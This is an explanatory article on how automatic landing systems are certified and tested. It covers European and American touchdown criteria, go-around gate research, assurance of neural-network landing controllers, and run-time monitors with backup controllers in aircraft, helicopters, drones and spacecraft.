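The monitor is allowed to miss every small error, because the aeroplane has enough margin to land safely anyway. Errors of 7.5 metres or more would break the requirement without a monitor, but the monitor catches nearly all of them. From 13.5 metres upwards, the highest permitted miss probability stays at 10 in a million, while a short landing becomes more likely as the error grows. The combined probability therefore rises towards the acceptable value of 10 in a million but does not exceed it. A full analysis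 repeats the calculation for landings that are too long or too far to one side, and for a faulty receiver in the ground station.

Category III rules also apply after touchdown. If the system steers the aircraft along the runway and has to keep working after a failure, the chance that the outer landing gear strays more than 21 metres from the centreline must be less than one in a million per landing. This limit applies until the aircraft slows to 40 knots.

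### The American criteria

In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, advisory circular AC 20-191, sets nearly the same probabilities for normal conditions. The probability is one in a million each for landing too short, too long, too far to one side or with excessive structural load, and one in ten million for a dangerous bank angle. The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method, and the FAA also accepts equivalent EASA criteria.

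The FAA uses the higher probabilities, mostly 10 in a million, for undetected faults in satellite guidance. For these faults it adds a sixth limit, on sideways velocity or sideslip, also at 10 in a million. Together, the six limits allow at most 51 landings in a million to fall outside one or more of them.

When a manufacturer analyzes equipment malfunctions, however, the FAA lets it assume a landing is safe if the aircraft meets just the three position limits. A very hard landing in the right place could satisfy that definition. Anyone comparing two claims of "safe landing" therefore has to check which definition each uses, even within the same circular.

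The FAA also requires that at least 95 percent of approaches that descend below 500 feet end in a successful landing, which the manufacturer shows over about 100 test approaches. In the others, the crew may go around, which means they add power, climb away and usually try again. The requirements therefore allow one abandoned approach in 20, but only a few dangerous landings in a million. A single success rate that counted both outcomes as failures would hide this difference.

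Human pilots add another source of variation. Some systems display guidance on a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who flies the landing by hand. For a new system of this kind, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots with different levels of experience.

### From a box for most landings to limits for nearly all

The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems (ALS)* (1971), or AC 20-57A, relied more on the typical spread of touchdowns. It set two "two-sigma" dispersion limits, which about 95.5 percent of landings would meet if the errors followed a normal distribution:

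- Touchdown points should spread over no more than 1,500 feet along the runway.
- The aircraft's centreline should be within 27 feet of the runway's centreline.

A two-sigma limit is a poor guide to the worst landings. A hypothetical aircraft whose outer wheels are 20 feet from its own centreline would exceed today's 70-foot limit if it landed more than 50 feet from the runway centreline. If its sideways errors are normally distributed and only just meet the 1971 limit, their standard deviation is 13.5 feet, so 50 feet is 3.7 standard deviations. The aircraft would exceed the 70-foot limit about 210 times in a million landings, whereas regulators now accept one. To meet today's figure, it would have to reduce its two-sigma spread from 27 feet to about 20, or further if large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts.

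The FAA recognised the problem in 1971. The same circular asked for a computer analysis to show that landing outside a larger area would be "improbable", but gave no number. Like the current limits, that area began 200 feet past the threshold and kept the outer wheels at least 5 feet from the runway's edge. It ended at the last point where the pilot could still see four bars of the touchdown lights, which works out at roughly 2,700 feet (823 metres). The boundaries have changed little since then. The main changes are the explicit probabilities and the added touchdown limits on structural load and bank angle.

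The FAA initially approved automatic landing systems for Category II, which requires better visibility than Category III. It wanted airlines to gain experience before relying on them in thicker fog.

The 27-foot figure still appears in EASA's rules for the roll along the runway. On any one landing, the chance that the point midway between the main wheels strays more than 27 feet from the centreline must be less than 5 percent.

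### Counting a successful landing in service

Certification covers a type of aircraft, but an airline also has to show that the system works in its own operation. A single landing cannot reveal a probability, so crews need a yes-or-no test. Kosovo's civil aviation authority reproduced the European guidance in AACK's *Operational demonstration Form Auto-Approach and Auto-Land Performance* (2016). An automatic landing counts as successful only if it meets all eight conditions:

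1. No relevant system fails.
2. The flare works.
3. The aircraft turns into line with the runway before touchdown, if it has a system for this.
4. It touches down between 60 and 900 metres past the threshold.
5. The outer landing gear stays within the edge of the touchdown lights.
6. The sink rate is not excessive.
7. The bank angle stays within its limit.
8. The steering along the runway works, if the aircraft has it.

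This is a joint criterion that covers the equipment as well as the touchdown state. A perfect touchdown after a relevant system failure does not count as a success, because the same failure might affect another landing. Some conditions still need numerical limits, because two airlines that define an "excessive" sink rate differently could report different success rates for identical landings.

Crews are also asked to record every attempt on the form, including abandoned ones. If they recorded only completed landings, a system that often forced them to go around could appear perfect.

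European rules now give airlines more responsibility for defining a successful approach and landing. EASA describes the regulation that took effect in October 2022 as performance-based and "technology-neutral". North Macedonia CAA's *OPS CHK 007 LVO Approval checklist* (2026) has inspectors check that the airline has set its own success criteria and collects enough data to support its safety assessment. These rules can accommodate new equipment, but they make success rates harder to compare between airlines.

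### Deciding before touchdown

A touchdown test comes too late to prevent a bad landing. Airlines therefore use a second joint test during the approach, whether a pilot or an automatic system is flying. At a set height, called a gate, the aircraft's speed, position, descent rate and configuration must all be within limits. If any of them is outside its limits, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around.

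In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues cite an industry finding that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. They also cite a review of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway, which found that a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of them. Many pilots consider the go-around criteria too complex or too strict.

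Campbell and colleagues, from the FAA and NASA's Ames Research Center, ran three experiments with airline pilots in full flight simulators to look for a simpler test. The pilots flew every approach by hand.

In the first experiment, 36 pilots began their approaches at 500, 300 or 100 feet. Some approaches started too fast, too high, off to one side or descending too quickly. The pilots had to land every time, even if they would normally have gone around, so that the results would include the worst unstable approaches. For a landing to count as good, the aircraft had to touch down 1,000 to 2,000 feet past the threshold, with the runway centreline between its main wheels and a sink rate of at most 6 feet per second.

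A second experiment, with 24 other pilots, added crosswinds and poor visibility. The same pilots tested a proposed set of criteria the next day. Their approaches began normally at 1,000 feet, but in many the simulator pushed the aircraft off its speed or path below 500 feet. The pilots could then land or go around.

Over the range tested, deviations at a height of 500 or 300 feet moved the average touchdown point by up to about 2 feet sideways and 100 feet along the runway. Deviations at 100 feet moved it by up to about 20 feet sideways and 500 feet along the runway. Pilots could correct most problems from 300 feet but not from 100 feet.

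Campbell and colleagues therefore propose a final gate at 300 feet. Crews would check the same criteria at 1,000 and 500 feet, where they could correct a deviation and continue. The table compares the proposal with typical airline criteria. A "dot" is a mark on the instrument that shows how far the aircraft is from the radio beam.

| Quantity | Typical criteria | Proposed criteria |
|---|---|---|
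| Height of the deciding gate | 1,000 ft in instrument conditions, 500 ft in visual conditions | 300 ft |
| Airspeed | From 5 knots below to 10–20 knots above the reference speed | From 0 to 10 knots above the target speed |
| Sideways deviation | Within half a dot to one dot | Less than one dot |
| Vertical deviation | Within one dot | Less than one dot |
| Descent rate | At most 1,000 ft per minute | No alert from the terrain warning system |
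| Engines | Above idle | Spooled up, so that power is available quickly |
| Flaps, landing gear and spoilers | Set for landing | Not listed |
| Bank | Wings level by 300–500 ft | Not listed |

The researchers added the engine condition because many pilots asked for it. Of the 24 pilots who tried the criteria, 14 found them acceptable and 10 did not. Half of the 24 would have changed the 300-foot gate.

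The findings on weather are less clear. Campbell and colleagues report in their discussion that wind affected touchdown more than any other variable in the second experiment. In their conclusions, however, they say that wind and visibility had little effect compared with the state of the approach, and they use this to support the same criteria in all weather. The target speed includes a correction for wind, which accounts for some of the effect, but the case for a single set of criteria is weaker than they suggest.

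The experiments also measured average effects over a few thousand landings, so they can't show how a 300-foot gate would change the rate of rare accidents. The simulated approaches had no passengers or schedules to pressure the crew. Pilots went around in 54 percent of the flights in the third experiment, far more often than in service.

Sharp limits also caused a problem with small deviations. Most of the Boeing 737 approaches that broke the speed limit and still landed were only 1 or 2 knots too fast, a difference that turbulence alone can cause. Their touchdowns were indistinguishable from those of stable approaches. Many pilots wanted the criteria to allow brief deviations. Campbell and colleagues agree that this deserves consideration, provided the crew has corrected the deviation by the time the aircraft descends to 300 feet.

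## Assuring learned landing controllers in aircraft, spacecraft and robots

A manufacturer that replaced a conventional automatic landing system with a trained neural network would have to meet the same touchdown limits. It could run much the same simulations and test flights, because these measure where and how the aircraft lands. But certification also covers how engineers developed the software, and their usual methods do not work on a network.

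### Why the usual software checks fail

Aviation software standards such as DO-178C assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If the flare must start at 15 feet, a reviewer can find and test the line that compares the measured height with 15. In a trained network, the flare results from thousands of numerical weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights and so cannot link each one to a requirement.

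Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. Testers of conventional software show that their tests have run every part of the code, since an untested branch could hide an error. But every neuron in a network contributes to some degree to every output, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. One simulated landing in calm air would do so without testing how the controller handles gusts.

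Engineers train a network on powerful computers, and converting it to run on the aircraft's smaller one may change its commands slightly through rounding or a different software library. A policy that keeps receiving height measurements can correct many small errors, but only touchdown tests on the converted network can confirm that it corrects these.

Reinforcement learning also makes training data harder to audit. In supervised learning, engineers train a network on examples with known correct answers, and an auditor can search those examples for gaps before training starts. A landing policy trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by flying. Those data depend on the simulator, the reward and the policy's earlier behaviour, so the auditor has to examine all three.

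### Guidance on machine learning in late 2026

Aviation standards assign software an assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). For machine learning, regulators have started with the less critical levels.

In Europe, EASA proposed general rules in November 2025 on trustworthy AI for systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026 and the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA's earlier guidance excludes levels A and B and accepts only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the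 responsible person may be remote or absent.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap contains no detailed certification rules, and applicants agree with the agency case by case on what evidence to provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose this level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA will approve "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, before "learning" systems, which keep changing.

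The joint standard comes from EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue covers supervised learning up to level C. A separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

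A learned policy that landed an airliner in fog would therefore fall outside the first issue, both because it would use reinforcement learning and because its failure near the ground could be catastrophic.

| | EASA | FAA | EUROCAE and SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The intended function and required performance, linked to the safety assessment | Measurable properties of the trained model | Functional requirements for the network and its data processing |
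| Operating conditions | A declared operational domain, with normal, abnormal and edge cases | A defined domain that the data must cover | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data |
| Evidence | Tests on independent data, limits on the error with new inputs, robustness tests and monitoring in service | Measurements of the deployed system | Records of development, plus checks that the installed network matches the trained one |
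| Reinforcement learning | Added in the June 2026 draft | No detailed rules in the 2024 roadmap | Left for a second issue |

The approaches differ most in how much weight they give to development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA finds the draft standard too focused on process and wants more evaluation of the finished product. The agency has listed six properties for applicants to address: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data.

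Some of these properties need a new definition for a landing policy. Precision, for example, compares the model's output with the expected output in the data. But many sequences of thrust commands can end in a safe landing, so there is no single correct command at each moment. The applicant could instead measure the error at touchdown against each limit.

The reward earned in training is not among the FAA's six properties or the evidence that EASA (2026) listed for a conference of aviation authorities. The joint standard's first issue excludes reinforcement learning, so the question does not arise there. Reviewers can still use a reward function as a design document, but the earlier examples showed that a high return is not evidence of safe landings.

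EASA also suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic. When an aircraft is two seconds from the runway, a pilot has very little time to notice a bad command, understand it and take over, so engineers may need an automatic safeguard instead.

### Switching to a backup in time

Run-time assurance places simpler, verifiable software around a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed one such arrangement, Simplex, in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, applies the idea to aircraft, with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery controllers around a complex function.

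For a landing, the monitor repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Read the vehicle's height, velocities, attitude and position from trusted sensors.
2. Predict the touchdown state if the learned policy keeps control until the next check and the backup then takes over.
3. Compare the prediction with every limit, allowing for errors in the sensors and the model.
4. Leave the policy in control if every limit holds. Otherwise, switch to the backup immediately.

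The safety argument depends on the order of these steps. The previous check showed that the backup could still succeed from the present state, so switching now is safe if the predictions and allowances are correct. A monitor that waited until a limit was broken would switch too late.

Consider a lander 20 metres up, descending at 8 m/s, with a touchdown limit of 1 m/s. Its backup can provide 1.5 m/s² of net braking, so it needs

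(8² − 1²) / (2 × 1.5) = 21 metres.

The switch comes a metre too late. Even with full braking from that moment, the lander would reach the ground at √(64 − 60) = 2 m/s, twice the limit, although nothing had gone wrong by 20 metres.

In practice, the monitor must switch earlier to allow for errors. Each row of the table adds an allowance to those above it.

| Allowance | Height needed at a measured 8 m/s |
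|---|---|
| None | 21.0 m |
| Half a second to detect the problem and hand over | 25.0 m |
| True speed 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 28.0 m |
| Braking 10 percent weaker than expected | 30.6 m |

The prediction also has to include the other limits. Suppose the lander switches to the backup at exactly 21 metres, directly above the pad's centre, but is drifting sideways at 5 m/s. The backup can reduce the drift by 1 m/s each second, and braking the descent takes 4.7 seconds. At touchdown, the vertical speed is 1 m/s and the sideways speed is only 0.3 m/s, but the lander is 12.4 metres from the centre. If the position limit is 10 metres, the landing fails, and a monitor that checked only vertical speed would not have predicted the failure.

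Regulators have not yet settled how much credit to give a network for having a run-time monitor and backup. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods being studied as a means of compliance. They report that EASA does not reduce a network's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show in the system's safety assessment that the monitor and backup contain the effects of a network failure.

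### Monitors in a helicopter and a drone

Leonardo's AW169 helicopter has monitors of this kind around a conventional landing controller. Gadarco, Capocchiano and colleagues describe the system in *Automatic Landing from Hover for Conventional Helicopters*. It helps crews land when dust or snow hides the ground. The pilot hovers above a clear spot and presses a button, and the helicopter descends vertically and touches down at no more than 100 feet per minute (0.5 m/s).

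| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The pilot moves the controls, or the helicopter leaves its position or moves too fast horizontally near the ground | The descent pauses |
| The descent rate passes a safety threshold | The landing mode disengages and the descent stops |
| Two estimates of ground speed disagree | The landing mode disengages and the descent stops |
| The pilot presses the go-around button | The helicopter climbs to 200 feet and stops over the ground before flying away |

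A pause disrupts the landing less than a disengagement, because the descent can continue once the helicopter is steady. Comparing the two speed estimates helps keep the monitor from relying on a faulty sensor. One estimate combines satellite and inertial data and the other uses only inertial data, so a satellite error makes them diverge.

Gadarco and colleagues scored test landings against ten pass-or-fail items. These included a ground speed below 1 knot and a descent rate below 100 feet per minute just before contact, no bounce or long slide, and a working go-around just before touchdown. A test point received the top rating only if it passed every item. It received the middle rating if it was safe but failed an item on accuracy or smoothness, and the lowest if the pilot had to intervene.

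The team approved only wind conditions with the top rating. Crews often have to rely on a wind estimate from far above the ground, so the wind at the landing site may be worse than they think. Excluding conditions with the middle rating left a margin for that error. The helicopter received its military type certificate in early 2025, after about 300 automatic landings for development and certification.

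In a plot of 40 landings at one wind strength, every path stayed within the 2-metre position limit below 10 feet. Even if those 40 were a random sample, the Bayesian formula from the section on testing would give only an 88 percent probability that at least 95 percent of such landings stay within that limit. The certification case also relies on failure analysis, simulated failures in flight and the other test landings.

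Gadarco and colleagues do not count needless interruptions, but Shankar and colleagues' tests with a drone on a moving platform give some idea of how often they occur. In 51 flights, eight of the ten early interruptions described earlier were needless. The monitor used the same speed estimate as the policy, so it could not detect the error in the flight where that estimate wrongly read zero.

### How spacecraft projects verify a touchdown

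A lunar or planetary lander cannot make repeated practice landings at its destination. Engineers therefore run dispersed simulations that randomly vary the lander's mass, thrust, sensor errors, starting state and landing terrain. The requirement usually combines a success rate with a confidence level, such as 90 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of landings meet the limits.

The confidence level limits the chance of accepting an inadequate design. For 90 percent confidence, a design with a success rate of only p₀ must have at most a 10 percent chance of passing all n simulations:

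n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln p₀.

| Required success rate | Simulations with no failures | Simulations with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 230 | 388 |
| 99.865% | 1,705 | About 2,880 |

The second success rate, 99.865 percent, is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the mean plus three standard deviations. Engineers call this a one-sided "three-sigma" requirement. If it applies to each of five limits separately rather than to the landing as a whole, the joint success rate could be as low as 99.325 percent, which means five times as many failures as a 99.865 percent joint rate.

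NASA's requirement for the Apollo lunar module shows how a project can also account for dangerous combinations. The module's legs had to withstand a tilt of up to 6 degrees and rotation of up to 2 degrees per second. The allowed horizontal speed depended on the vertical speed:

| Vertical speed | Highest horizontal speed |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 ft/s (2.1 m/s) | 4 ft/s (1.2 m/s) |
| 8.5 ft/s (2.6 m/s) | 2 ft/s (0.6 m/s) |
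| 10 ft/s (3.0 m/s) | 0 |

Between 7 and 10 feet per second, the limit falls linearly. This excludes the combination of a hard landing and a fast drift, much as the sloping edge does in the earlier tip-over model.

Engineers still had to check simulations of the legs against hardware. They dropped full-size test vehicles, and also one-sixth-scale models to study whether the lander would tip over. They chose that scale because the critical speed for tipping over is proportional to √(gL). Earth's gravity is about six times the Moon's and the model is one-sixth the size, so the two changes cancel and the model on Earth tips over at the same speed as the full-size lander on the Moon.

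Drop tests, like an airliner's test landings, check the simulation rather than establish a success rate. They can show whether the simulation correctly predicts leg compression, sliding and tipping, especially near the limits of permitted speed and tilt.

The same process could test a learned controller, provided its weights stay fixed and the simulations include the version that runs on the flight computer. Drop tests would establish which touchdown states the controller has to achieve, but they would add little evidence about the controller itself, since they start after it has stopped acting.

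### Drones and ground robots

EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation Systems Performance Standard for RPAS Automatic Take-off and Landing* (ED-283, 2021) sets minimum requirements for automatic landing systems on fixed-wing drones that fly under instrument rules and land at airfields of low or medium complexity without visual help from the remote pilot. Most studies of learned drone landing use multirotors, often landing on moving platforms, so the standard does not directly apply to them.

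Researchers in this area write their own success criteria. Hennecken's thesis, *Autonomous UAV Landing on Stochastic Maritime Targets* (2025), limits the drone's horizontal distance from the target and its velocity and attitude relative to the target. The velocity limit applies to the total speed rather than to each direction. If that limit is 1 m/s, a drone that descends at 0.8 m/s and drifts at 0.8 m/s fails, because its total speed is 1.13 m/s. It would pass if each direction had a separate limit of 1 m/s. However, a total-speed limit treats sideways and vertical speed as equally dangerous, which may not suit the landing gear.

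Small drones may also give regulators early experience with AI. In a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA says its safety expectations are highest for scheduled passenger flights and lower for experimental flights and drones. The agency hopes to learn from AI in experimental aircraft without first requiring the assurance an airline would need.

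Safety standards for industrial robots also use separate limits. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, limits both force and pressure for different parts of the body. A contact has to stay within both limits, because even a light touch with a sharp edge can produce high pressure. ISO has since moved this material into its main standard for industrial robot systems.

The same specification describes a monitor similar to the one for landing. A robot may keep moving near a person only if it can stop before they meet. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s. The robot travels 0.1 metres in the 0.1 seconds it needs to react and 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it needs to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds, so the robot must begin to react when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for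 sensor errors.

These safety limits differ from the success rates in robotics research, because a robot that stands still satisfies the contact limits but has a task success rate of zero. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) combines safety and task success in its main example, a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. It extends to reinforcement learning an established method for building an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to evidence.

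For a ground vehicle, engineers can test the two requirements separately, because stopping is usually safe. An aircraft may delay or abandon a landing attempt, but it eventually has to land within the limits, so failing the task can also mean an accident. The robot-hand protocol described earlier would suit landing if its criteria included every touchdown limit and abandoned attempts were counted separately from unsafe touchdowns.

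### The cost of caution

Separate limits and cautious monitors also reject landings that would have been safe. Leonardo excluded some winds that had produced safe landings with imperfect accuracy or smoothness. In the switching example, the allowances raise the height at which the monitor must act from 21 to 30.6 metres. They also tighten the touchdown limit. If the true speed may exceed the measured speed by 0.5 m/s, a monitor enforcing a limit of 1 m/s can accept a measured speed of at most 0.5 m/s.

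The monitor may interfere most with a capable policy. For example, a learned policy that can brake at 2 m/s² can be descending at 9 m/s at a height of 20 metres and still land at 1 m/s. A backup that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² would need 26.7 metres to slow to 1 m/s, so the monitor would interrupt a flight that was going to end safely.

Even an accurate monitor can make more needless switches than useful ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 descents would end outside the limits. A monitor that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of the others makes 99 useful switches and 999 needless ones.

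Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what happens after the switch. For a drone that can hover and try again, avoiding a crash is worth ten short delays. An airline has less freedom, because needlessly interrupting eight flights out of 51 would violate the FAA's requirement that 95 percent of approaches be completed. For a lunar lander, an aborted descent may end the mission.

Designers can reduce the cost without relaxing the limits:

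- **Measure more accurately.** Halving the half-second delay in the switching example would lower the required height by 2.1 metres.
- **Train the policy to stay where the backup can succeed.** If the policy in the example braked at 1.2 m/s² instead of 2, it would stay within the backup's ability, ignoring the allowances for error. Descending from 33 metres would take about 1.2 seconds longer. Shankar and colleagues' stopping-margin penalty encourages this kind of behaviour.
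- **Limit combinations directly.** The largest pair of separate speed limits that fits inside the lunar module's requirement is 7 feet per second vertically and 4 horizontally. This would rule out about 18 percent of the permitted combinations.

These measures help only if the backup is good enough. In Jiang and colleagues' rocket simulations, the learned policy succeeded in 97.39 percent of flights and the conventional controller in 8 percent. Suppose a monitor could switch control to the conventional controller, and that controller still succeeded 8 percent of the time after a switch. If the monitor detected every failure in time, it would save 8 percent of the 2.61 percent of flights that the learned policy would fail, raising the overall success rate by about 0.2 percentage points. False alarms in 1 percent of the other flights would lower it by about 0.9 points, so the rocket would land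 safely less often with the monitor than without it.
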